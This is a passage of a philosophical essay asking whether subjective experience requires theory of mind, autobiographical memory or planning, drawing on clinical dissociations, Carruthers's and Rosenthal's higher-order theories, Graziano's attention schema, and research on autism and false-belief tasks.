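# Whether subjective experience requires theory of mind, autobiographical memory or planning

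## What is being asked, and how a clinical case can answer it

A being has subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to smell a rose, have a toothache or see red. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what other abilities a mind needs to have any experience at all, and three are common candidates. One is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, perceptions and feelings to others. Another is autobiographical memory, a person's memory of their own life, which includes events they can relive and facts such as where they went to school. The last is planning, choosing a sequence of actions by comparing their expected results before acting, which often draws on the ability to imagine a specific event that one might live through.

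Healthy adults have theory of mind, autobiographical memory and the ability to plan, and they also have experiences, so studying them cannot show whether experience depends on any of these abilities. Brain injury and unusual development sometimes leave a person with one capacity but without another. Neurologists call this a dissociation, and dissociations are the main evidence on this subject. How much a given case proves depends on what "experience" and "requires" mean, and people have used both words loosely.

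### Experience, access and self-consciousness

The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature, but nothing it is like to be a table. No accepted definition breaks experience down into simpler parts. Block (1995) concedes in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that one can really only point to it.

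In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel defines the term through examples and counterexamples, more carefully than most. His examples include the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, a tune sung in the head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His counterexamples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and your disposition, before anyone asks, to answer "twenty-four" to six times four. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious feature that the examples share and the counterexamples lack. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether having an experience always involves some awareness of oneself as having it. He is right to, because a definition that included self-awareness would settle much of the present question by stipulation.

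Experience is easy to confuse with access. In Block's terms, a state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. (He gives speech the least weight, so as not to exclude chimpanzees.) Experience and access usually occur together. A driver who sees a red light, for example, has the experience and can also reason from it. But experience may occur without access. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, you heard the drill all along, but the noise became available to your thinking only at noon. He admits that this rests on introspection, and a sceptic can reply that you did not experience the drill until noon.

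Block has to invent a case of access without experience. He starts from blindsight, a condition in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people reporting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter makes them guess whether that region contains an X or an O, they do remarkably well. They can also reach for and grasp objects there with about 80 per cent of normal accuracy or better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001). But they guess only when someone prompts them, so Block counts the information as neither experienced nor accessed. He then imagines a "superblindsighter", unlike any real patient he knew of, who needs no prompting. This person spontaneously has the thought that there is an X, without any visual experience of it.

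Self-consciousness, by contrast, means having a concept of oneself and being able to use it in thinking about oneself. In one test, experimenters paint a spot on the forehead of an anaesthetised animal and watch what it does when it wakes and sees itself in a mirror. Chimpanzees between 7 and 15 years old usually try to wipe the spot off. Monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Block comments that even if monkeys and dogs have no self-consciousness, no one should deny that they have pains. This argument is thin because it relies on common sense, which defenders of higher-order theories think they have grounds for overruling here. On these theories, a state is conscious because the subject represents, or is disposed to represent, being in it. Still, anyone who has shown that a creature lacks a concept of itself needs a further argument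 to conclude that it feels nothing.

All three capacities plainly bear on self-consciousness, but whether someone has subjective experience is a separate question. A man who remembers nothing of his past has less to go on when he asks who he is. We might be tempted to call him "not fully conscious" for that reason, but his memory loss doesn't settle whether he can taste his coffee.

The term "social recognition" is also ambiguous. As a name for theory of mind, it means recognising that others have minds, which is a different skill from recognising a particular individual. Block describes LH, a Harvard student who, after a car accident, could not recognise even his mother by sight, and whose girlfriend began wearing a special ribbon so that he could identify her. Being unable to tell which person he was looking at is different from failing to see that she was a person with thoughts of her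 own. Philosophers influenced by Hegel use "recognition" to mean acknowledgement by other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) cites Axel Honneth for the view that various forms of self-consciousness depend on this acknowledgement. A prisoner whom every guard ignores lacks it but still knows that the guards have minds.

### Kinds of necessity

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary to open it without violence, but may not be sufficient, since someone inside may have bolted it. The dispute about experience concerns necessity. Even if planning is necessary for experience, there could be good planners that feel nothing.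 Planning might also be decent evidence of experience without being necessary for it. The same entry distinguishes a reason for thinking that something is so from the reason why it is so.

Claims of necessity also differ in when the capacity has to be present.

A capacity is constitutively necessary for experience if experience cannot exist at any moment without it. Water is the simple comparison, since a glass cannot hold water at any moment without holding mostly H2O. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has made a claim of this strength about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes him calling self-awareness "a conceptually necessary condition" for being a subject of phenomenal feelings. (Strictly, "at any moment" also covers things that merely keep experience going, such as a supply of oxygen. The looseness is harmless.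 Someone who has experiences without the capacity shows both that experience does not consist in it and that experience does not run on it.)

A capacity is developmentally necessary if experience could not have arisen without it. A debate about language and thought illustrates the idea. Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, points out that children with better language do better on false-belief tasks, in which they must work out what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Language may therefore help to build theory of mind, but it does not follow that adults use language whenever they think about other minds. Carruthers cites a man with severe aphasia, whom the researcher Varley studied in detail. He could neither produce nor understand sentences, had little left but nouns, and had lost every word for believing and wanting. He still drove and managed the family finances,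 and he passed the standard tests of false belief and deception once the testers explained them with nouns and mime. Even if he had needed language to develop theory of mind, he no longer needed it to understand other people.

Evolutionary necessity concerns the history of the species. The legs of land vertebrates evolved from the fins of fish, so they would not exist without fins, but no dog needs a fin at any point in its life. Similarly, someone might hold that experience evolved only in lineages whose members already kept track of one another's minds.

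If a woman is feeling pain, the constitutive claim implies that she has the capacity now, the developmental claim that she had it at some time, perhaps long ago, and the evolutionary claim that some of her ancestors had it.

### The argument from a clinical case

A clinical case bears on the constitutive claim in three steps:

1. This person lacks the capacity.
2. This person has experiences.
3. So the capacity is not constitutively necessary for experience.

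The reasoning is valid as long as the patient has the experiences while lacking the ability. One good case is enough to refute the claim, because the claim covers every experience of every subject. A patient who had lost both theory of mind and all signs of experience would prove much less, because the same injury might have destroyed two independent things, as a coma takes away nearly everything at once.

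Suppose a patient, Agnes, has had a stroke that spared her speech and her reasoning about objects but badly damaged her understanding of other minds. Her husband puts his glasses in a drawer and goes out, and their son then moves them to a shelf. When asked where her husband will look first, Agnes says the shelf, because that is where the glasses are. She fails every version of this task, in words or in pictures, and can no longer see why anyone would lie or keep a secret. She therefore lacks theory of mind. One morning she picks up a hot pan, drops it, swears, and holds her hand under the tap. She later tells the nurse that her hand throbs and that the pain is worse than yesterday's headache, and for two days she opens doors with the other hand. She therefore has at least one experience, pain. If both descriptions are right, theory of mind is not constitutively necessary for experience.

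Agnes's inner life may have changed a great deal. She may no longer feel embarrassed, for instance, if embarrassment depends on imagining what others think. But a single experience, such as feeling her hand throb, is still enough to refute the constitutive claim.

### Four ways to resist it

A defender of the claim can first dispute that Agnes has lost theory of mind. She talks to the nurse, which suggests she expects someone to understand her. Perhaps her loss is only partial, and a remnant of it is all that experience needs. Answering this objection requires a patient whose loss is close to total, both on many kinds of test and in daily life.

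Brain scans are a limited guide to how much capacity a damaged brain structure retains, because the remaining tissue may contain few neurons. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* discusses three people with early damage to the hippocampus, a structure on which memory for lived events depends. Their hippocampi had between 43 and 61 per cent of the normal volume, but the article cites a suggestion that a shrinkage of about 40 per cent already means the loss of nearly all hippocampal neurons.

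A patient's loss can just as easily be overstated. K.C., a Canadian man who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981, could not remember any event from his life or imagine a future one. Some researchers inferred that patients like him lack "temporal consciousness". Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, object that the meaning of the phrase had shifted. K.C. knew that nobody can undo the past, and he weighed delayed rewards against immediate ones much as healthy people do. The first step of the argument must therefore specify exactly what the patient has lost.

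K.C.'s case also shows why someone might appeal to compensation. He kept many facts about his own life, such as when he was born and that his brother had died, and a defender of the requirement could suppose that these facts did for his experience what relived events do for other people's. Agnes, likewise, might get by on learned rules ("when he goes quiet, leave him alone"). Testing this idea requires a case in which the substitute is missing too. The extreme case is a being that lacks all three capacities, which is why infants and animals are relevant. But if learned rules can stand in for theory of mind, then theory of mind itself is not necessary. At most a being needs one or the other, and the defender would have to explain what the two have in common that could affect whether a burn hurts.

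Another response is that Agnes needed theory of mind earlier in life. Perhaps her decades of ordinary social life before the stroke made her a subject of experience who could later do without the capacity. This response concedes that experience can continue without theory of mind and claims only that it can't develop without it. Testing that kind of claim requires someone who never had the capacity in question, and for memory of lived events, some people come close. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes Jon, who suffered severe damage to both hippocampi as a newborn and has had difficulty remembering episodes from his past throughout his life. H.C., the subject of *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, was born prematurely, and her hippocampi are about half the normal size. Her memory for events never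 developed normally, though she graduated from a mainstream high school and was engaged to be married by 23. Neither description rules out some memory for events, so even these cases leave some room for the reply about partial loss. No human patient can test the evolutionary claim, since every patient has ancestors who had the capacity, so testing it would require animals from lineages that never had it.

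The remaining objection is that the evidence doesn't show that Agnes feels anything. Pulling a hand away can be a reflex, and blindsight patients act on information they report no experience of. Her words are stronger evidence, but people can produce words out of habit, and the superblindsighter is at least conceivable. To answer this objection, a case needs several kinds of evidence that agree: unprompted and detailed reports, lasting changes in behaviour such as favouring the other hand, and the usual bodily signs. The person's language and reasoning should also be unimpaired. K.C. is a fair example, since *Memory as Social Glue* lists his intellect, language, visual perception and working memory as intact.

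A patient's good reports of her experience can make it harder to show that she lacks theory of mind. To report a pain, Agnes has to represent herself as being in pain. This takes metacognition, the ability to represent or monitor one's own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorists who treat thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other minds as two aspects of one general ability. If they are right, her fluent account of the throbbing is evidence that she has experiences, but it also weakens the claim that she lacks theory of mind. Studying a baby or a patient who cannot speak avoids this overlap, but then the only evidence of experience is behaviour and physiology.

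## Theories on which experience depends on understanding other minds

On some theories, experience requires the ability to think about one's own mind. If the same ability is used to think about other minds, then on these theories someone who lacks it has no experiences. Peter Carruthers defended a theory of this kind in 2000. On his theory, if Agnes had lost all theory of mind, she could not feel her burnt hand throb. Carruthers has since abandoned the theory, but it is still the fullest attempt to explain why feeling pain would depend on understanding minds. Other theories require only thoughts about oneself, or use social life to explain where consciousness came from.

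### Carruthers's theory of 2000

Much perception occurs without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes, who does no better than chance when asked to report the angle of a slot. Yet when she posts a letter through the slot, she turns her hand to the right angle almost as well as anyone. Her visual system registers the angle, though she has no experience of it. A theory of experience has to explain what ordinary perception has that D.F.'s lacks.

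In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, a chapter of his book *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Carruthers uses the example of seeing a ripe tomato. Your visual system represents the tomato's colour more finely than your words for shades of red can describe. A short-term memory store holds this representation where other systems, which Carruthers calls consumers, can use it. One consumer forms beliefs about the things around you, and another works out what to do. If you had only these two, Carruthers argues, your visual system would still represent the tomato as red and you could decide to pick it, but you would have no subjective experience of seeing it.

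The next step is consumer semantics, the view that what a mental state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. If you believe a forecast that the afternoon will be cold and wet, your belief is partly about wetness even before you conclude that it will be wet. Carruthers thinks this is because you are disposed to draw that conclusion. He thinks perception works in the same way. People who wear spectacles that turn the image upside down fumble at first, but if they can move about and handle things, the scene eventually looks upright again. Their eyes still receive an inverted image, but the systems that plan and control action have learned to use it differently, and this has changed what the perception represents.

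For Carruthers, theory of mind is a further consumer of perception, and it has to be fairly sophisticated. He draws on the psychologists Henry Wellman and Josef Perner, who held that a two-year-old thinks of seeing as a kind of contact, so if Mum's eyes are on the box, she knows everything there is to know about it. By four, most children understand that seeing puts a person in a state that captures only some features of a thing and can be mistaken, which lets them distinguish how a thing is from how it seems. A theory-of-mind system that can draw this distinction can use your perception of the tomato to judge "it seems red" as easily as "it is red", and the first judgement stands even if you discover that the kitchen has a red bulb.

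Your perception is available to a system that could use it to judge "seems red", so by consumer semantics it already represents "seems red" as well as "red". You don't have to think anything about your experience, because the disposition to make that judgment is enough. Carruthers identifies the "seems red" content with the subjective feel of seeing red. This also explains why you find only more redness when you try to concentrate on your experience of the tomato instead of the tomato itself. Both contents concern the same redness, so attending to either leads you to it.

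On the usual evolutionary account, our ancestors needed to predict and outwit one another, and the faculty that let them do so also gave them the idea that things can seem different from how they are. Sebastián (2016), in *Consciousness and Theory of Mind*, traces how Carruthers's view of this faculty developed. In 2000, Carruthers supposed that we understand other minds and our own through one mechanism, with a separate mode of access to each. By 2006, he held that reading other minds came first, and that we know our own by turning the same faculty on ourselves.

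Critics have mostly attacked the idea that a disposition could make a state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, ask the reader to feel their left foot. Before being asked, the reader was disposed to notice the foot but probably wasn't aware of it. Carruthers can reply that the second content is already there before anyone thinks about it, just as "wet" is already part of the belief about the weather. This reply is reasonable if consumer semantics is correct, but many philosophers reject that theory in favour of the view that a state's content depends on what causes it.

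A more serious weakness is that the examples do not show a consumer turning a perception that feels like nothing into one that feels like something, as the theory requires. The upside-down spectacles show only that consumers can change what an already conscious perception represents. Pain is also a difficult case, as Carruthers recognises, because there seems to be no difference between being in pain and seeming to be in pain. One reply he considers is that pain is a perception of the body, much as seeing red is a perception of a surface, so the distinction does apply. Even so, it is hard to believe that a burn hurts only because the sufferer could understand that it might merely seem to hurt.

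### Animals, infants and a change of mind

A creature that doesn't understand seeming has perceptions with only one content, so on this theory there is nothing it is like for it to see or to be hurt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers accepted that most animals therefore have no subjective experience. On Wellman and Perner's timetable, neither do very young children, though Carruthers suspected that the relevant ability develops considerably earlier. He also discussed the question the theory raises about autistic people. Carruthers attributed our conviction that animals have feelings to a careless assumption. When we imagine what a dog feels, our imagining is conscious, and we assume that the dog's state is too. But we also imagine what other adults feel, and nobody concludes that they feel nothing. Sebastián thinks the theory's exclusions don't refute it but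 are a reason to prefer a rival that avoids them.

Carruthers's *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017) answers his own earlier arguments against first-order theories. These theories explain experience by how the mind represents the world and the body, without requiring it to represent its own states. Diana Pérez, in *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation of Phenomenal Consciousness?*, also argues that first-order theories can withstand his objections. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Carruthers adopted global workspace theory, which holds that a perception is conscious when working memory sustains it and so makes it available to many systems at once, including those for reasoning and report.

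In a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Jonathan Simon explains why Carruthers gave up his old theory for global workspace theory. Carruthers set four conditions for a good theory. Among them, it must treat experience as finer-grained than our concepts and as the sort of thing that prompts philosophical puzzles, such as whether two people with identical brains could feel different things. He concluded that only his old theory and global workspace theory met all four conditions, and that global workspace theory was simpler. On his new view, theory of mind still supplies the concept of a perceptual state that people need to puzzle over their experiences, but they can have the experiences without it.

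Carruthers nevertheless holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals and babies have subjective experience. *The Positive Semantic Argument* starts from the way each of us picks out experience from the inside, as "states like this". On this account, asking whether a monkey has states like this means asking what it would judge if it had the dispositions that underlie our use of the phrase. But a monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own perceptions, and its mind would be quite unlike a real monkey's. Carruthers concludes that the question has no answer for real monkeys, or for human infants.

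Jonathan Birch, in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, objects that Carruthers applies a double standard. Carruthers holds that future science could not overturn the intuition that consciousness does not come in degrees, yet he gives up the equally natural intuition that a creature either is conscious or isn't. Simon points out that a term can refer to a natural kind even when its users have no kind in mind. "States like this" might therefore refer to a definite brain process that monkeys share, in which case there is an answer to whether monkeys are conscious and we just don't know it. On the later view, Agnes is an easier case than the monkey. She can think "this throbbing is worse than yesterday's headache", so nothing prevents us from counting her pain as conscious, however little she understands her husband.

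### Higher-order theories without other minds

David Rosenthal's higher-order theory defines a conscious state in terms of thoughts about oneself, without reference to other people. Weisberg and Rosenthal start from the principle that a state is conscious only if its subject is suitably aware of being in it. If a man were in pain but wholly unaware of it, they argue, we would not call his pain conscious. A person becomes aware of a pain through a separate thought, roughly "I am in pain", which must seem to them to arise without inference or observation. Rosenthal requires this thought to occur, whereas Carruthers required only a disposition to have it. The thought is normally unconscious itself, so the person need not be introspecting, and there is no regress in which each thought needs another to make it conscious.

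This requires the man to have concepts for thinking of himself and for classifying his states. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that comparative concepts such as "lighter than" and "darker than" can meet much of the second requirement, even though people can tell apart far more shades than they can name. Carruthers raised a related worry about the number of higher-order thoughts needed. Someone looking down on a city from a tower block seems to see trees, cars, roofs and sky all at once, and it is hard to believe that the brain produces a higher-order thought for every detail. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people overestimate how much they see at any moment, especially away from the centre of their gaze, and that the mind can represent a dense grove of trees as a group. This reply reduces how much higher-order thought is needed, but does not explain why a thought should make anything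 feel like something.

Rosenthal's best-known argument that thoughts about our experiences give them their character is based on wine-tasting. Most wines taste much alike to a novice, but after a course that teaches her new concepts, the same wines taste distinctly different. Carruthers replies, convincingly, that "smooth" and "fruity" are concepts of the wine. The novice has learned to perceive wine better, which can happen without any new thoughts about her own mind.

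Rosenthal also allows that a higher-order thought can produce an experience even when the state it is about does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of dental patients who feel pain under the drill although the relevant nerves are dead. He argues that fear and vibration lead them to think they are in pain, and that this thought is enough to make them feel it. Ned Block finds this hard to reconcile with how awful pain is, because it is not obvious why merely thinking one is in pain would hurt. The patients might instead be imagining pain vividly, or their expectation of pain might be causing ordinary pain.

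Rocco Gennaro wants a higher-order theory that leaves room for animals and infants to have experiences, so he tries to reduce the concepts it requires. He treats the higher-order thought as part of the conscious state, not a separate state directed at it, and argues that the thought can be simple. In 1996 he suggested that an animal without the concept of experience could still think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are its experiences of red and green. In 2004 he suggested that it might have the concept of seeing green, which is simpler than that of experiencing green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for the second proposal. In one sense, seeing green only means having something green in one's line of sight, and an animal could think that without thinking about a mind. A richer concept of seeing would be about a mental state, but it is not obvious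 that most animals have that concept. The first proposal faces the same difficulty, since "this" could just as well refer to a leaf as to an experience.

Other theories of this type share Gennaro's problem. Simplifying the required thought lets a theory include more creatures, but it also weakens the reason to call it a thought about one's own mind. Even Rosenthal's demanding version probably doesn't exclude Agnes, though, because she can plainly think "I am in pain". It would exclude her only if thinking about her own mind and thinking about her husband's were the same ability.

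### The attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano connects the two abilities differently. In his attention schema theory, attention is a physical process in which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. The brain controls an arm with the help of a body schema, a running model of where the arm is and how it is moving, and Graziano proposes that it controls attention with the help of a similar model. This simplified model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and represents attention as something like an invisible hold that the person has on an object. When the systems for thought and speech draw on the model, the person concludes that she has an inner awareness of, say, an apple. Graziano thinks that explaining how the brain reaches this conclusion, and why the person is so sure of it, is enough to explain awareness. People who distinguish having experiences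 from being convinced that one has them will object that he has explained only the conviction.

People also need to keep track of what others are attending to, since someone who has noticed an apple is more likely to take it. Graziano also hypothesizes that the brain models other people's attention with some of the machinery it uses to model its own. He looks for this machinery mainly around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, above and behind the ear. In *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (2011), he and Sabine Kastner predicted that damage to the shared machinery should disturb a person's own awareness as well as the ability to perceive awareness in others.

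Their main example was neglect, which often follows damage to this region on the right side of the brain. A patient with neglect may leave the food on the left half of the plate and seem unaware of it. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan described a woman who looked at two drawings of a house, one with flames coming from its left side, and said they were the same. When they asked which house she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't burning. Some information about the flames had reached her brain without her being aware of them, much as in blindsight.

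Neglect supports the theory only moderately. Many neurologists regard it as a disorder of attention itself, and if attention to the left side fails, awareness of that side could fail too, whether or not the brain has a schema. Patients also stay fully aware of things on the right. Neurologists diagnose neglect from what patients miss in the space around them, without checking whether they still understand other people, so a diagnosis can support only half of the prediction.

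Kelly, Webb and colleagues tested the overlap more directly in healthy people in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others* (2014). They scanned volunteers who were judging what a cartoon face was aware of, and found activity in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. They then used magnetic pulses to disrupt the sites that had been active in each volunteer. The pulses affected the volunteers' own ability to detect visual stimuli, in a way that resembled neglect. Pulses to nearby sites that had not been active in the social task had no significant effect. This is the best evidence for the shared machinery because it involves an intervention and not just a correlation. However, the pulses changed detection only temporarily, and nobody lost experience.

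The same laboratory then published two brain-scanning studies in 2021. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues had people read stories in which they or someone else attended to an object, either deliberately or because it caught their eye. Activity patterns in the left temporoparietal junction distinguished the two kinds of attention. In *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction*, Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues used a visual cue that predicted where a target would appear. When people were aware of the cue, they used it to direct their attention to the target, and the right temporoparietal junction was active. When they were unaware of it, the cue still drew attention to itself, but they could not use it to find the target, and the scanner detected no such activity. This fits the idea that awareness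 helps to control attention. Neither study shows that the same neurons model oneself and others, because a patch of cortex that looks uniform in a scanner contains many neurons and can have several functions.

In Graziano's account, experience requires a model of one's own attention. It does not depend on theory of mind, even if he is right about the overlap. A solitary animal could use such a model to control where it looks, and Graziano has suggested that simple versions are widespread among vertebrates. An injury that destroyed the shared machinery might take away both awareness and social understanding, but an injury that affected only the social use of the model would leave awareness intact.

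### Accounts of social origins

Nicholas Humphrey, Chris Frith and Wolfgang Prinz each give social life a large role in their accounts of consciousness, but they mostly use it to explain how we come to know about our minds.

Humphrey argued in the 1970s and 1980s that consciousness evolved as an "inner eye" that lets people observe their own feelings and use them as a guide to what others will feel and do in similar circumstances. On this view, people understand others through self-knowledge, which reverses the order in Carruthers's later view. The account explains why introspection is useful, but it assumes that there are feelings to introspect. Humphrey later tried to explain the feelings themselves with a different account, given in *Sentience* (2022) and earlier books, in which sensations evolved from the body's responses to stimuli as those responses turned inward.

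Frith suggests that the purpose of the kind of metacognition people can put into words is to let them share their experiences and so make better decisions together. In a 2010 experiment described in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Frith and others asked pairs of people to look for a faint visual target and discuss their answers when they disagreed. When partners had about equally good eyesight, the pair did better than its better member did alone, apparently because the partners could tell each other how sure they were. Better joint decisions are a good reason for people to be able to report how clearly they saw something. But both partners had their experiences before they discussed them, and the benefit of discussion does not explain why seeing feels like anything.

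Prinz makes the strongest claim of this kind in *Emerging selves* (2003). He imagines early humans who were used to receiving messages from other people and made sense of thoughts that came from nobody else by treating them as messages from an inner person. They thus came to have a self modelled on the selves they perceived in others. Prinz presents this as an account of subjectivity, but a thought has to occur before anyone can wonder where it came from, and someone who has never wondered about this can still feel hungry. His account is more plausible as an explanation of self-consciousness in the sense that Block distinguished from experience.

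### Does experience come first?

Sebastián turns the supposed dependence round. If we need experiences in order to understand certain things about other minds, then it is odd to suppose that experience came from understanding other minds. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We attribute felt states, such as pain and pleasure, to other people.
2. We ordinarily do so by drawing on felt states of our own.
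3. So experience comes before that part of theory of mind.

The first premise implies that we attribute more than states that track the world and guide behaviour. If I think you have seen that the fridge is empty, I may mean only that you have taken in the information, but if I think you have toothache, I mean that it hurts. Sebastián supports this with a 2007 study by Gray and colleagues, who asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a frog and a robot. One question was whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more likely to feel pain. The answers fell into two groups, one concerning experience and the other concerning agency, such as self-control and memory. People rated a baby high on experience and low on agency, and a complex robot very low on experience and moderate on agency, so they evidently do not treat feeling as just part of being able to think and act.

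He supports the second premise with an example about what makes an attribution correct. A woman who has never had an orgasm can often tell from someone's behaviour that they are having one. Suppose the most intense pleasure she has known came from a piece of chocolate, and she assumes that an orgasm feels like that. After she has one herself, she will say that she had been attributing the wrong feeling to other people. Her attributions change because they draw on what she has felt herself.

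Sebastián's claim is about how ordinary people actually come to understand feelings, and it seems right. He allows that someone might learn what a feeling is like in some other way. He also allows that a person blind from birth can attribute experiences of red, meaning whatever red things typically cause in people who can see. But that meaning depends on other people in the community having the experience, so it would not be available in a community where nobody had ever felt anything.

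A defender of Carruthers can accept both premises and the conclusion, because the conclusion is only about part of theory of mind. Perhaps theory of mind evolved in two stages. In the first, our ancestors attributed to others only states that track things and guide behaviour, which they could do without having experiences to draw on. They then applied this simpler ability to themselves, which made their own perceptions conscious. They started attributing feelings to others only in the second stage, once they had feelings themselves.

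Sebastián replies that the second stage would have given no evolutionary advantage. On Carruthers's theory, the feel of an experience is nothing more than its functional role, so the simpler faculty was already enough to predict everything that others would do. Attributing feelings as well would take extra brain structures, which would not have evolved and persisted without some benefit, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

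This is the weakest part of his case. Once our ancestors had conscious states and a faculty that could use them, attributing similar states to others might have needed little or no new brain tissue. It could also have saved effort, since it is often easier to imagine how one would feel than to work out from a theory what someone will do. Abilities can also arise as by-products, as reading did, since nothing in the brain evolved for it.

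There is also independent evidence that people have more than one way of tracking minds. In *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?*, Apperly and Butterfill propose that infants and some animals have an efficient but inflexible capacity for this, which persists in human adults alongside a more flexible one that develops later. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* describes a simple system that could pass many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such. These proposals make a two-stage history more believable, but Carruthers's theory requires a system that can distinguish being from seeming, and a system without a concept of representation could not judge that a tomato merely seems red. His first stage must therefore be richer than the minimal system but still lack a concept of feelings. This is possible, since someone can understand that a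 stick in water looks bent to another person without considering what that experience feels like, but no one has shown that our ancestors passed through such a stage.

Sebastián extends the argument to theories that require only metacognition. If we know our own minds by using the same faculty that we use to read others, those theories face the same problem as Carruthers's. If the two abilities are entirely independent, as Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have proposed, Sebastián finds a contradiction, because reading other minds requires experience, and experience on these theories requires metacognition. Reading other minds would therefore depend on metacognition. The remaining option, which Alvin Goldman favours, is that metacognition came first. Sebastián doubts that metacognition would have been useful enough to evolve on its own, citing evidence that people are surprisingly poor at monitoring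 and controlling their own learning. His charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, because one ability can rely on another without sharing its mechanism, as reading relies on sight. Metacognition may also have been useful for other purposes, even if people use it badly when studying.

The argument depends mainly on the second of its two stated premises, which is strong enough to establish that experience comes before our understanding of other people's feelings. But to refute Carruthers, Sebastián needs a third premise, that no simpler theory of mind came earlier and made experience possible. He supports it only with the argument about how much energy brain tissue uses, which is not enough. A patient who no longer understood even that a thing might look different from how it is, but still complained in detail of a burn, would be stronger evidence than this speculation about our ancestors.

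## Experience in people who have difficulty reading other minds

In the 1990s Carruthers believed that many autistic people have trouble understanding that a thing can look different from how it is. Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and social interaction and often involves repetitive behaviour and intense interests. Many psychologists at the time explained it as an inability to understand minds. Combined with the theory Carruthers published in 2000, this explanation implies that some people who talk, go to work and complain of headaches have no experiences, which hardly anyone would accept. The psychologists had overstated the inability, but they and their critics gathered useful evidence about what people experience when they find other minds hard to read.

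### The false-belief task and "mind-blindness"

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about someone who is mistaken. If a character's belief is true, a child can predict what the character will do just by knowing where things are, so only a false belief shows whether the child is keeping track of the character's mind.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness* (Frith and Happé, 1999) describes the two most common versions of the false-belief test. In one, Sally puts a marble in her box and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to a basket while she is away. Most four-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, while younger children often point to the basket. (Agnes's test with the glasses was a task of this kind.) In the other, a child sees a tube of Smarties, says that there are sweets inside, and then discovers a pencil. The experimenter asks what a friend who hasn't looked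 inside will say. A four-year-old answers "Smarties" and a younger child answers "a pencil". Children under four also tend to claim that they themselves had thought it was a pencil.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to 20 autistic children, most of whom failed. The researchers concluded that autistic children lack a theory of mind, and Baron-Cohen later popularised the word "mindblindness". In the strongest version of this account, people are born with a specialised mental system for understanding minds, and autism results from damage to it.

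Carruthers, in *Autism as Mind-Blindness* (1996), argued that such damage should also impair people's knowledge of their own minds. He compares knowing your own mind to reading an X-ray. A trained doctor sees a tumour immediately, but only because she has a theory of what tumours are and how they appear on film. Similarly, you know immediately that you want tea, but only because you have a theory of what wanting is. Carruthers thinks the specialised system supplies this theory, so someone with a damaged system would recognise their own mental states slowly and unreliably, or not at all.

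This argument is about self-knowledge, and it needs a further premise to support a conclusion about experience, since a person could have experiences without being able to identify them. Carruthers accepted this in 1996, when he wrote that autistic people surely have thoughts and emotional feelings and merely find it hard to know what these are. His 2000 theory provides the missing premise, that how a perception feels depends on the system that could judge how things seem.

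Some of his evidence came from false-belief tasks, in which Baron-Cohen had found that autistic people had as much trouble remembering their own recent false beliefs as attributing false beliefs to others. Frith and Happé add a 1989 experiment in which either the child or the experimenter looked into a box. Only 13 of the 23 autistic children, whose average age was 13, understood that the person who had looked would know what was inside. Every child who answered correctly about their own knowledge also answered correctly about the experimenter's.

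Other results pointed the opposite way. Naito and colleagues reported in 1995 that autistic people who failed to attribute a false belief to someone else could still remember their own. Carruthers replied that they only had to remember what they had just said, which takes no understanding of belief. His reply is fair, but it also shows how much the results can depend on the wording of a question. All of these tasks also test understanding of beliefs and knowledge, and a child who can't say whether he knew or guessed what was in a box may still see the box.

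### Hurlburt's three volunteers

Carruthers's remaining evidence bore more directly on experience. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had developed a method in which people carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. At each beep they note what was in their mind just then, and an interviewer later asks them about it. People usually report a mixture of inner speech, mental images, feelings, and thoughts without words or pictures.

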